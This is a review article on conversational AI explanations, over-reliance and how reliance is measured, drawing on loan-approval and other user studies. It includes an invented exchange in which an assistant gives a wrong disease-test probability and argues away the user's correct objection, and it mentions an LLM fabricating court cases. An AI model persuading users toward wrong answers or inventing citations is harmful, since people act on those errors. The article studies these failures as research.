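# Conversational AI explanations: over-trust, persuasion and safeguards

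## What a conversational explanation is and how reliance on it is measured

Conversational assistants answer questions in ordinary language and usually give reasons for their answers. Most run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it. A conversational explanation is an explanation of an AI output given in dialogue, so that the user can ask follow-up questions. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people, hoped that explanations would help users catch a system's mistakes. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), some experiments found that explanations can help people and AI do better together, but most did not, and many found that explanations made people worse at deciding when to follow the AI.

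A person tests positive for a disease that one person in a thousand has. The test gives the right result 99% of the time, for ill and healthy people alike. The person asks an assistant whether they probably have the disease. The assistant says yes, almost certainly, because a test that is right 99 times in 100 leaves only a 1% chance of a mistake. The person asks whether the rarity of the disease changes this. The assistant calls this a good question and explains that rarity only matters before the test, because the test result replaces the one-in-a-thousand figure with a better one. The reply is polite and addresses the objection, but it is wrong. Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and 99 of those test positive, but so do 999 of the 99,900 healthy people. Only 99 of the 1,098 positive results come from ill people, so the person's chance of having the disease is about 9%.

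The user's follow-up question should have exposed the error, but the AI responded with a second argument that removed the user's doubt. A printed leaflet with the same mistake would have left the objection unanswered.

That exchange is invented, but people do act on convincing falsehoods from assistants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention lawyers who unknowingly submitted a court brief citing six cases that an LLM had made up. They also took 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI went wrong, and had three language models label the ones in which people relied on an AI system without adequate checking. The number of such reports grew between 2015 and 2025 as AI use spread, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents. This is limited evidence, since the count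 depends on what people choose to report and the labels cover AI systems of every kind.

### Accounts of the model and arguments for the answer

People use "explanation" to mean two different things. It can mean an account of how the model reached its output, including which parts of the input mattered and how the model processed them. It can also mean an argument that the output is right, made of reasons a person could check without knowing anything about the model. The assistant's remark about a 1% chance of a mistake is an argument. The text alone doesn't show whether anything like that argument took place inside the model before it produced "yes".

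Whether someone needs an argument for the answer or an account of the model's workings depends on what they are doing. The person with the positive test needs only a good argument, while an engineer who wants to know why a model keeps failing on rare diseases needs the account. Problems arise when a reader mistakes a fluent argument for an account of the model's workings, and then trusts the answer more because those workings seem sensible.

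An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its output. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the answer is right. A faithful explanation is most useful when the answer is wrong. Had the person seen that the "yes" came from leaving out the one-in-a-thousand figure, they could have spotted the mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes work on "imperfect" explanations, where the prediction and its explanation can each be right or wrong independently of the other.

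Plausibility seems the easier of the two to achieve. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes, summarizing earlier experiments, that people given long text explanations tend to believe the plausible-sounding ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, made a related distinction between two strategies for explaining a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates it, such as a decision tree (a branching series of questions) that imitates a much larger system. A descriptive strategy makes the simple model match the complicated one as closely as its form allows. Researchers can measure the match, for example by the mean squared error between the two models' outputs. A persuasive strategy gives up some of that match to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or limits. Herman's example is a 40-level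 tree that a researcher cuts off at level 10 because nobody can take in the full one.

So "persuasive" in Herman's sense covers a good deal of honest simplification, and the shortened tree may well help people find errors. A narrower definition works better for measuring behaviour. Under this definition, an explanation is persuasive if it raises acceptance of an answer without raising discrimination, which is how much more often a user accepts right answers than wrong ones. This doesn't require intent, so the explanation in the disease example could be persuasive even though the assistant had no motive to deceive.

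Herman's worry was about the way researchers evaluate explanations. If they score a method by asking people how well they understand or trust the result, then methods that agree with what people already expect will do well, and this includes expectations that are false. Journals then publish the top-scoring methods, others copy them, and after a few rounds nobody may know which features won the users over. Herman proposed building the most faithful explanation first and simplifying it in a separate step, so that one can see what the simplification costs. The other proposal was to write the user's expectations openly into the quantity that the explanation method minimises, with a term of the form

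C × Σ (y_user − y_expl)²

where y_user is what the user expects for a given case, y_expl is what the explanation predicts, and C, between 0 and 1, stands for how far the user trusts their own judgment over the explanation. The term grows as the explanation departs from the user's expectation. A designer who includes it is buying agreement, but can see the price and change it. This is a position paper with no experiment behind it, and Herman concedes that collecting what users know is expensive and never complete. It also doesn't carry over neatly to assistants. When an LLM writes its reasons in prose there is no second model whose error one could compute, so a loss of faithfulness is much harder to notice.

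### Trust is a poor stand-in for reliance

Much of the field initially assumed that explaining a system should make people trust it more. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, follow earlier reviewers in calling this the explainability-trust hypothesis and report that the evidence for it is mixed or inconclusive. One reason is that a good explanation sometimes ought to lower trust. They point to the paper that introduced LIME, an early and popular method that shows which parts of an input influenced a prediction. In one of that paper's examples, the explanation reveals that an automated decision relies on a false causal link, which is a reason to reject the decision. In its general remarks, though, the paper presents explanation as a way to get people to trust and use machine learning.

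Reliance means acting on the AI's answer, whereas trust is an attitude towards the AI. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who doesn't trust a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still looks like the best option. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice. Questionnaires therefore measure reliance imperfectly. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on the AI correlated at r = .425 with how often they followed its recommendation, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

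Visser and colleagues argue against simply aiming for less trust, because a user who trusts less accepts fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Such a user lacks the ability to find reasons against relying on the system in the particular cases where relying on it would be a mistake. They suggest treating distrust as a separate dimension from trust, so that a person can trust a system a good deal and still watch it closely. They admit that few people have tested the idea.

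The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands how something works better than one does. Someone may feel sure they know how a door lock works until a friend asks them to draw one. An explanation can strengthen the illusion because following each sentence feels much like understanding the subject. The person with the positive test, for example, would probably leave the conversation believing that they now understood medical tests. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) offers the illusion as a possible reason for the over-reliance seen in its loan-approval experiment. To show that people have the illusion, a study has to measure both how well they think they understand and how well they actually do, and find that they overestimate their understanding.

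### The measures

To measure reliance, researchers give people questions with known answers, show them the AI's answer, and record what they decide. Over-reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

Many studies also ask people to answer once before they see the AI's advice and again afterward. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of their 22 experiments. Schemmer and colleagues explain that without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone whose final answer matches the AI's weighed the advice and accepted it or had thought the same all along. But in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) note that people may cling to an answer they have already given, and that outside the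 laboratory they often don't form one before they look at the AI's suggestion.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers |
| Switch rate | first answers changed to the AI's ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's |
| Acceptance of right answers | right AI answers accepted ÷ all right AI answers |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers |
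| Discrimination | acceptance of right answers − acceptance of wrong answers |
| False trust | wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all AI answers accepted |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | wrong first answers changed to right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice |

The agreement and switch rates (many papers say "fraction") measure how much people rely on the AI, but not whether they should have. False trust, which appears in work on displayed reasoning, measures behaviour despite its name. It is the share of wrong answers among those a person acted on.

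Schemmer and colleagues proposed RAIR and RSR, which cover only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. In a yes/no task, exactly one of the two must then be right, so every disagreement counts toward one of the ratios. RAIR is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when their own was wrong, and RSR is how often they kept their own answer when it was right. A user who always gives in scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and a user who never gives in scores the reverse, so either number alone can mislead.

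In their own experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with advice from a classifier. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the classifier's verdict, a form of explanation that involves no conversation. The researchers picked the reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time. RAIR was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference right at the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.05). RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not significant. They concluded that the highlighting had not just made people follow the AI more, since that would have lowered RSR significantly.

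That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval for the change in RSR from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 5, so RSR could have fallen by as much as the 9 points that RAIR gained. There is also little data per person. Because first answers were right a bit over half the time, each participant had roughly four disagreements of each kind. The result is compatible with either better judgment or simply more acceptance of advice.

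*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. Explanations that included examples led people to take more good advice (higher RAIR) than explanations that only listed important features, but also to give up more of their own right answers (lower RSR) than when they had no explanation. The intervals are very wide (1.0% to 24.6% for the fall in RSR), so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

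Studies of reliance define their terms differently, so comparing them requires checking each one's definitions. Raees and Papangelis found three conflicting schemes in the 22 experiments they reviewed. If a person starts with a wrong answer, the AI gives the same one, and the person keeps it, this is over-reliance under the traditional scheme. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case because the AI didn't change the answer. The formulas for over-reliance also differ. If someone disagrees with the AI 40 times, is right in 20 of those cases, and switches to the AI's answer in 10 of the 20, over-reliance is 25% of all disagreements, the formula used in the review's appendix, or 50% of the cases where the advice was wrong.

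Even "appropriate reliance" has more than one threshold. Schemmer and colleagues say people reach it when they perform better with the AI than either does alone, which the participants in their own study did not. One formula in Campagner et al. (2026) gives a score of 1 if RAIR and RSR are both perfect and 0 otherwise, a standard that hardly anybody could meet.

### One hundred answers

Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes/no questions, 70 of them correctly. Without an explanation, a user accepts 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, so the user accepts 49 right answers and rejects 15 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes/no question leaves the user with the right one, so the user decides correctly 64 times.

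A persuasive explanation raises acceptance by 20 points for both right and wrong answers, to 90% and 70% respectively. The user now accepts 63 right answers and rejects 9 wrong ones, for 72 correct decisions. An informative explanation also raises acceptance of right answers to 90% but lowers acceptance of wrong ones to 30%. The user then accepts 63 right answers and rejects 21 wrong ones, for 84 correct decisions.

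Then keep the user's habits as they are and let the assistant get only 30 of the 100 answers right.

| | No explanation | Persuasive | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts right answers | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Accepts wrong answers | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 20 points | 60 points |
| Correct decisions, AI right 70 times | 64 | 72 | 84 |
| False trust, AI right 70 times | 23% | 25% | 12.5% |
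| Correct decisions, AI right 30 times | 56 | 48 | 76 |
| False trust, AI right 30 times | 62.5% | 64% | 44% |

The persuasive explanation gains 8 correct decisions with the better assistant and loses 8 with the worse one, though it does the same thing to the user both times. The reason is simple. If both acceptance rates go up by an amount d, the user gains d times the number of right answers and loses d times the number of wrong ones:

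change in correct decisions = d × (right AI answers − wrong AI answers)

With d = 0.2, this is 0.2 × (70 − 30) = 8 in the first case and 0.2 × (30 − 70) = −8 in the second. It would be zero if 50 of the 100 answers were right. The informative explanation adds 20 correct decisions in both cases because it helps whether the answer is right or wrong.

So accuracy can rise through persuasion alone whenever the AI is right more often than wrong, as most systems in use presumably are. An experiment that reports only higher accuracy with explanations hasn't shown that anybody got better at spotting errors. The persuaded user in the first case also acts on 21 wrong answers instead of 15. If acting on a wrong answer does much more harm than missing a right one, as it might with a drug dose, the user could be worse off despite making 8 more correct decisions. And the persuaded user's 72 correct decisions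 are barely more than the 70 they would get by accepting every answer unread.

Schoeffer and colleagues make the same point more generally. If an AI is right 70% of the time, a user who follows it in exactly 7 of 10 cases can be anywhere from 40% to 100% correct, depending on which 7 they pick. Conversely, a user who is 70% correct may have followed the AI anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time. Measuring reliance therefore requires knowing how often people follow the AI, how often their final decisions are right, and how often the AI is right. The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2024), a research group at Northwestern University, makes a similar separation. It reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and AI together performed worse than ideal decisions would have, and attributed only a small part of that loss to over- and under-reliance and the rest to other sources.

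In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language to AI advice raised the score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns against reading the higher score as better discrimination between right and wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI also didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice. These results don't rule out a benefit, but they give no evidence that the explanations helped people find errors.

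False trust needs the same caution, because it depends on the AI's error rate as much as on the user. Among accepted answers,

wrong ÷ right = (wrong AI answers ÷ right AI answers) × (acceptance of wrong ÷ acceptance of right)

As in the rare disease example, the first factor, which describes the AI, corresponds to the rarity of the disease, and the second, which describes the user, corresponds to the quality of the medical test. A persuaded user, who accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, has a false trust of 44% if the AI is right half the time and of about 4% if it is right 95% of the time. Experimenters often choose the mix of right and wrong answers themselves, as Schemmer's group did with its hotel reviews, so a false-trust figure from a laboratory doesn't measure how often users of a real product act on errors. Someone who knows both acceptance rates can recompute the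 figure for another error rate, but only by assuming that people behave the same way with a better or worse system. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that behavior does change, with people tending to rely too much on automation that performs well and too little on automation that often fails.

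## How dialogue systems explain AI decisions, and how people relied on them

When a loan officer tells an applicant why the bank turned her down, she usually asks a question, and the officer's reply depends on what she asks. Most explainable AI (XAI) methods produce only a chart or a ranked list. Tim Miller, a computer scientist who surveyed social science research on explanation, argued that explaining involves two processes. In the cognitive process, someone works out what caused an event and selects a few of the causes as the explanation. In the social process, they pass this on to another person until that person knows enough to understand the event. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) builds on this account. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the psychologist Tania Lombrozo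 likewise argued that explanations emerge from a conversation between the two sides.

People who work with explanation tools wanted dialogue too. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers, all regular users of tools such as LIME. When asked what would make explanations more useful, 24 of the 26 brought up dialogue on their own, and one more wanted it when asked about it directly. They imagined questioning a model as they would question a colleague about a diagnosis. Twenty-three wanted to ask follow-up questions, 17 wanted the system to pick the explanation method, and 24 wanted it to state how accurate its explanation was, since they had no way of telling.

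These interviews are good evidence of demand, at least among people who already use such tools, but they can't show that dialogue leads people to make better decisions. Lakkaraju and Slack also had some stake in the answer, since they built a dialogue system, TalkToModel.

Madumal and colleagues studied how explanatory conversations are structured, using 398 of them from journalists' interviews, Supreme Court transcripts, question-and-answer threads on Reddit and logs of people talking to chatbots. They labelled each piece by hand with categories such as why question, explanation and counter-argument, then used the labels to derive a protocol, a set of rules for which move may follow which. In this protocol, a dialogue opens with a question, an argument or an unprompted explanation. The explainer answers a question or first asks what it means. The listener can then acknowledge the explanation,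 ask for more or dispute it. A dispute opens a smaller dialogue inside the main one, where either side can concede, counter or explain further before the explanation resumes.

People often argued when they explained things to each other, except in the Reddit threads, but they hardly ever argued with chatbots. The protocol has no step to test whether the listener has understood, although an older model by the philosopher Douglas Walton does. In Madumal's data, the listener just acknowledged the explanation, and five of the six kinds of dialogue most often ended with an explanation. A system built on this pattern stops when users have no more questions, even if they only think they understand (an illusion of explanatory depth).

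To test the protocol, the researchers had 14 people play the railway game *Ticket to Ride* while an assistant predicted the opponent's moves, based partly on where the opponent was looking. A person secretly wrote the assistant's messages. Of 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol, but that person had instructions to follow it and to end any dialogue in which the player broke it, so some of that agreement was inevitable. The test also didn't measure whether anyone understood the predictions better.

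### From a question to an answer

Lakkaraju and colleagues sketched a dialogue system in which one part interprets the question, another runs an explanation method, a third writes the reply, and a screen displays it. In an invented example of its use, an applicant with no credit history wants a large loan. The model scores her application 20 out of 100 and recommends refusing any that score below 50. The loan officer asks why she was turned down.

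The system first matches the question to an intent, a type of request it can handle. The system in He et al.'s loan experiment had five intents, each tied to one explanation method.

| What the user wants to know | Method | What the system returns |
|---|---|---|
| Which features mattered most here? | SHAP | How strongly each feature counted for or against the decision |
| What is the smallest change that would flip the decision? | MACE | A description of that change |
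| What if the applicant's details were different? | What-If | The model's decision for the edited profile |
| How does one feature affect decisions in general? | Partial dependence plot | A chart of predictions as that feature varies |
| Which steps led to this decision? | Decision tree | A path through a series of yes/no questions |

Suppose the system reads the officer's question as a request for the most important features and runs SHAP. The method starts from the average score of all applicants, say 70, and divides up the distance to this applicant's 20. Suppose also that applicants without a credit history average 35 and applicants who want a loan this large average 60. The missing credit history then costs 35 points if one takes it into account first (from 70 to 35) and 40 if one takes it into account second (from 60 to 20). SHAP averages over the possible orders:

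credit history: ½ × [(35 − 70) + (20 − 60)] = −37.5

loan size: ½ × [(60 − 70) + (20 − 35)] = −12.5

The two numbers add up to −50, the change from 70 to 20. The eleven features in He's loan data can be ordered in nearly 40 million ways, so practical tools use shortcuts instead of trying every order.

The system then puts the numbers into words, explaining that the missing credit history counted most against her, followed by the size of the loan. The officer asks what would happen if she borrowed half as much. The system has to keep track of who "she" refers to, change the loan amount and run the model again. The new score is 40, which is still a refusal. If the officer had asked for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, the system might have answered that she would score 65 with a credit history.

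Errors can occur at every stage. The question "Why was she turned down?" might be about which facts weighed most, what she could do about the refusal, or whether it was fair. Three of the five methods can answer a "why" question, each differently, and none of them addresses fairness. The officer sees one answer and may not realise that the system chose among several interpretations of the question.

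The method may also describe something other than the model that gave the advice. In He's experiment, the advice came from XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, but the decision path users could view seems to have come from a single ordinary tree. If so, the path described a stand-in for the model, much like the simplified trees Herman wrote about. An explanation can also correctly identify the smallest change that would reverse a decision and still be useless to the applicant, for example if the change is having a credit history, which takes time to build.

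Putting the result into words adds its own risks. Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a made-up conversation about lung cancer predictions. The assistant is "highly confident" of its reasons because the explanation has high fidelity, meaning it matches the model closely, but a doctor could easily think the patients really are at high risk. When the user is surprised that living in a city matters so much, the assistant replies that it has a significant effect, since changing it can flip the prediction for 4 of the 15 patients. The effect would seem smaller if the assistant said that the prediction stays the same for the other 11.

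The officer might follow up by objecting that the applicant has paid her rent on time for ten years. Madumal's protocol classifies this as an argument, but a menu of five questions gives the officer no way to raise it. A language model accepts any sentence, but it may answer from general knowledge without running an explanation method, or just agree with the officer.

Even if every stage works, the officer learns why the model refused but not whether it should have. SHAP calculates its values the same way for a mistaken refusal as for a sound one, and the resulting explanation is equally clear. The officer can catch the mistake only if something in the explanation looks wrong, and noticing that requires a fair amount of knowledge about lending.

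### Menus, typed questions and language-model agents

The simplest way to avoid misreading a question is to let people choose from a list, as He's rule-based chat did with buttons and drop-down menus. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) also used this approach in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*. They decided against typed questions because each click maps to exactly one answer, and because they estimated that language understanding like TalkToModel's would require processing around 40,000 phrases for a new dataset. With a list, however, users can only ask what the designers thought of. The order of the menu may also affect which explanations people open. In the loan experiment, users of the two rule-based chats opened the partial dependence plot about 14 times each over ten loans, while users of the LLM agent, who saw its suggested questions in random order,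 opened it fewer than 4 times.

TalkToModel lets users ask questions in their own words about a model that predicts, for instance, diabetes or loan default. According to Zhang and colleagues, its replies come from templates and it handles only a limited set of requests. According to He and colleagues, most participants preferred it and did better with it. Mindlin and colleagues note that evaluations of TalkToModel and other systems found a preference for chat over dashboards but did not rigorously test whether people understood the model any better.

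*ConvXAI* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to scientific writing. One model labels each sentence of a paper's abstract as background, purpose, method and so on, and another scores how well the abstract's style fits a chosen conference. The writer can ask ten types of question about this feedback, such as which words led the system to label a sentence "purpose" and how to change the sentence so that it is labelled "background". The language model GPT-3 writes the suggested revision. Such an explanation also tells the writer how to get a different label, which the writer can do without improving the abstract.

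In an LLM agent, the language model handles the whole conversation. The agent in He's study ran on GPT-4, which is now an old model. It interpreted each message, called one of the same five methods and elaborated on the result in prose. Its 61 users sent 1,946 messages, about three per loan, and about 40% of them were based on the suggested questions. Some users asked the agent whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. None of the five methods answers that, so unless the agent declined or repeated the existing advice, its reply would be GPT-4's own assessment of the applicant.

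Zhang and colleagues trained a model to discuss explanations that users already had in front of them. They worried that it would make convincing but false statements, particularly because discussing explanations involves a lot of causal reasoning. In each of five rounds, the model generated 2,000 practice conversations, a separate detector removed the replies it classified as false, and the researchers retrained the model on the rest. The detector correctly classified 79.5% of sentences that weren't in its training data, so filtering presumably helps, but a fair number of falsehoods would still get through.

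### Ten loan decisions

He and colleagues tested how people use such systems. They recruited people online, gave each the same ten loan applications, and analysed the responses of the 306 who passed every attention check. Participants first decided alone whether an applicant was creditworthy, then saw the AI's advice and decided again. They earned £4 plus £0.05 for each correct decision. The researchers chose the applications so that the advice was right in seven cases and wrong in three. The model was highly confident in two of the three wrong cases. Its 70% accuracy was still higher than that of twenty people in a pilot study, who got about 60% right without any AI.

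Everyone received the advice, and the groups differed only in how it was explained, if at all. One group had no explanations. A second had a dashboard with a tab for each of the five explanation methods, and a third used the same methods through the rule-based chat.

A fourth group used what the researchers call an evaluative chat. Participants in every group named the three features that most influenced their first decision, and this chat brought those features up again. It offered to show how one of them affects creditworthiness in general, or compared the person's criteria with those in the AI's explanation. The idea came from evaluative AI, a proposal that systems should offer evidence for and against a person's own decision. The fifth group talked to the LLM agent.

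The last three rows of the table are not in the paper but follow from its averages. The agreement rate counts right and wrong advice that people accepted, while accuracy counts right advice they accepted and wrong advice they rejected. With three wrong answers in ten,

right advice accepted = (agreement + accuracy − 0.3) ÷ 2

wrong advice accepted = (agreement − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 2

as shares of all ten loans. Dividing by 0.7 and 0.3 gives the acceptance rates.

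| | No explanation | Dashboard | Rule-based chat | Evaluative chat | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |
| Agreement rate | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Switch rate | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
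| Accepted right advice | 76% | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| Discrimination | 6 points | 1 point | 3 points | 0 points | −6 points |

People with any of the four explanation interfaces agreed with the AI significantly more often than people without one, and they gave up significantly more of their own correct answers when the advice was wrong (lower RSR). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059), and every group averaged below the 70% they would have scored by accepting all the advice. The rule-based chat seemed to help people switch to correct advice when their own answer was wrong (higher RAIR), but the overall test for RAIR (p = 0.026) did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers used because they were testing several hypotheses.

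The calculated rows fit the definition of a persuasive explanation. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice by roughly 9 to 14 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 15 to 23. With the LLM agent, people accepted wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. The exact figures are uncertain because rounding alone could move each discrimination value by up to 2 points, and the accuracy differences behind them may well be due to chance. They are too uncertain to conclude that explanations made people worse at telling right advice from wrong, but there is no sign that explanations made anyone better at it.

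The researchers found no significant difference in trust or appropriate reliance between the evaluative chat and the plain one. RSR was 0.26 with the evaluative chat and 0.23 with the plain one, and the agreement rates were 0.85 and 0.89. The researchers suggest that prompting people to reflect on their criteria may have pushed them toward under-reliance, but gaps this small are weak evidence for that. The evaluative chat also reminded people of their criteria only after they had seen the AI's verdict, which may have been too late to change much.

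### How much the loan experiment shows

The experiment is better evidence about explanations than about conversation. The big difference was between people who got no explanation and people who got any kind. Reliance, trust and self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two rule-based chats. The hypothesis about understanding was not supported. For trust, the one significant result was that people with a dashboard or a rule-based chat found the system more understandable and predictable than people with no explanations did. But according to the abstract, conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. The conclusion is more careful, with only "slightly" better understanding and trust.

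The case against the LLM agent is stronger but also has problems. Participants' RSR was significantly lower with the agent than with no explanation or the dashboard, but not significantly lower than with the rule-based chats. He and colleagues also added the LLM agent group as a follow-up, after preregistering (publicly committing to) their hypotheses for the other four groups. They seem to have recruited its members separately, in which case random assignment doesn't rule out pre-existing differences between them and the other participants.

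RSR also rests on very few decisions. Each person saw three wrong AI answers, and only those where the person's own first answer was right could count. Someone who made the same three mistakes as the AI has no RSR, and the average then depends on how the analysts treat such people. Based on the agreement and accuracy figures, people without explanations rejected an average of 0.9 of the three wrong answers, and users of the LLM agent rejected 0.2. Across 61 people, that is roughly 55 rejections against 12, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. But the wrong answers were on the same three loan applications for everyone, and a different three might have given a different gap. If the explanations for these loans were unusually convincing, the experiment can't separate that from a general effect.

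Users of the LLM agent also had the lowest score for objective understanding of features. The researchers calculated this score by comparing the three features a participant named with SHAP's ranking for the model, giving more credit for matches near the top. But participants named the features that had influenced their own decision, so someone who understood that the model gave the most weight to credit history, but thought this was wrong, would score low. Across participants, a higher score went with more agreement with the AI (r = 0.47) and a lower RSR (r = −0.30). One would expect the correlation with agreement if the score partly reflects how far people had adopted the model's criteria. If the score measures understanding, one would hope that a higher score would not go with a lower RSR.

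The researchers suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth. People who rated the explanations as more useful, or who felt they understood the features better, tended to have a lower RSR (r = −0.30 and −0.29). The illusion would produce this pattern, but so would a general tendency to trust automation, which correlated with both the ratings and RSR. The experiment didn't test for the illusion directly, for example by asking people to rate their understanding, predict the model's decisions on new applicants, and then rate their understanding again. Trust doesn't explain the LLM agent's result, since its users reported slightly less trust than users of the other explanation interfaces, though the difference wasn't significant.

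Fatigue might also explain why people relied on the advice, since someone on their eighth loan after 50 minutes could accept it whether or not it was convincing. Participants had to look at at least two explanations per loan before they could move on. The researchers had set the pay for a 30-minute task, but the LLM group took 62 minutes on average. Across the five groups, RSR fell with each increase in time, from 0.57 at 22 minutes to 0.11 at 62. This pattern doesn't establish that fatigue was the cause, because the groups differed in other ways and more time could also mean that people took in more of the explanations.

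### Studies where conversation helped

Mindlin and colleagues found the clearest benefit. Their participants had to predict whether a model would class a person as earning more than $50,000 a year, given details such as age and occupation. They first made some predictions using only their intuition. In a learning phase, they then saw the model's predictions together with explanations. One group got all the explanations at once in a written report, while the other clicked on questions in a chat window and received the same explanations one at a time. Finally, everyone predicted the model's output for the original cases again, without help.

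The chat group, who clicked on questions, did better in the final test than the group who read a report (p = 0.004), although the two groups had started at about the same level. Based on the test statistic, a randomly chosen person from the chat group would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the report about 65% of the time. People in the chat group did not feel that they understood more and were not more confident, which is roughly the opposite of an illusion of explanatory depth.

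There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the researchers recruited 200 people and analysed 107. One of their filters removed anyone who justified a final answer with "Work Life Balance", a meaningless feature that they had planted and that the explanations always ranked last. People who cited it had presumably not understood the explanations, so the filter removed some of those who learned least. Because it did so after the groups had received different treatment, it could distort the comparison, though a large distortion is less likely because the groups ended up almost equal in size (54 and 53). Second, participants in this "dialogue" chose what to look at next but never typed or argued. That choice may be what helps, in which case a well-designed dashboard should do the same.

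The researchers also compared the 15 chat users who improved most with the 15 who improved least. Those who improved most tended to ask about the most important features first and then look at the effect of changing a single feature. Both groups rated the single-feature explanations least useful, so users' opinions of an explanation may be a poor guide to what they learn from it.

Zhang and colleagues tested free-form conversation. Sixty people who weren't AI experts looked at explanations of image classifiers, such as maps showing which parts of a picture influenced the result. A third then discussed the explanations with the specially trained model, a third with the untrained version, and a third read background material on their own. The group that used the specially trained model scored highest on comprehension, acceptance, trust, and choosing the best of several AI models from the explanations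 alone.

Two of those outcomes, acceptance and trust, would rise just as much with a persuasive explanation as with an informative one. "Acceptance" here means that people felt the explanations improved their experience and intended to use them again, and higher trust is good only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Choosing the best model is a better test, because people can get it wrong. Of the outcomes in the studies that favour conversation, it comes closest to measuring discrimination, but it concerns whole models, so someone can pick the better of two classifiers and still accept every mistake it makes.

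Shen and colleagues had 13 people revise abstracts with ConvXAI and with a graphical interface that offered the explanations in collapsible panels. Most found the chat more useful for understanding the feedback and improving their text. Eight of them returned for a second study, so the 21 users reported in the paper's abstract include eight people counted twice. In the second study, the chat seemed particularly valuable for writing quality, but the system's automatic scores didn't match the human evaluators' judgments. If the automatic scores are wrong, a writer who raises them has relied on bad feedback, and the experiment would record this as an improvement.

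Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, compared a chatbot with a dashboard in a more realistic setting. They analysed data from 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries, after exclusions and dropouts. The managers answered questions about a simulated factory's machines, alarms and maintenance records. About half used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and the rest used a dashboard with the same data. Each manager did three tasks of increasing difficulty.

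| | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest task: accuracy and time | 93%, 81 s | 86%, 118 s |
| Middle task: accuracy and time | 87%, 209 s | 83%, 181 s |
| Hardest task: accuracy and time | 47%, 380 s | 50%, 339 s |

Chatbot users found the work less demanding than dashboard users did, although the gap narrowed after the easiest task. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. On the easiest task, Figliè and colleagues report a 95% interval of 2 to 13 points for the chatbot's lead in accuracy, but they contradict this in their discussion by describing the differences within each task as non-significant. Chatbot users were clearly faster on that task, but no longer had an advantage by the middle one. Figliè and colleagues attribute this to the dashboard keeping many figures in view at once, while chat users have to remember earlier replies or scroll back to them. A user comparing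 two explanations of a loan decision in a chat would have the same difficulty. The tasks always came in the same order, so practice may account for some of the change.

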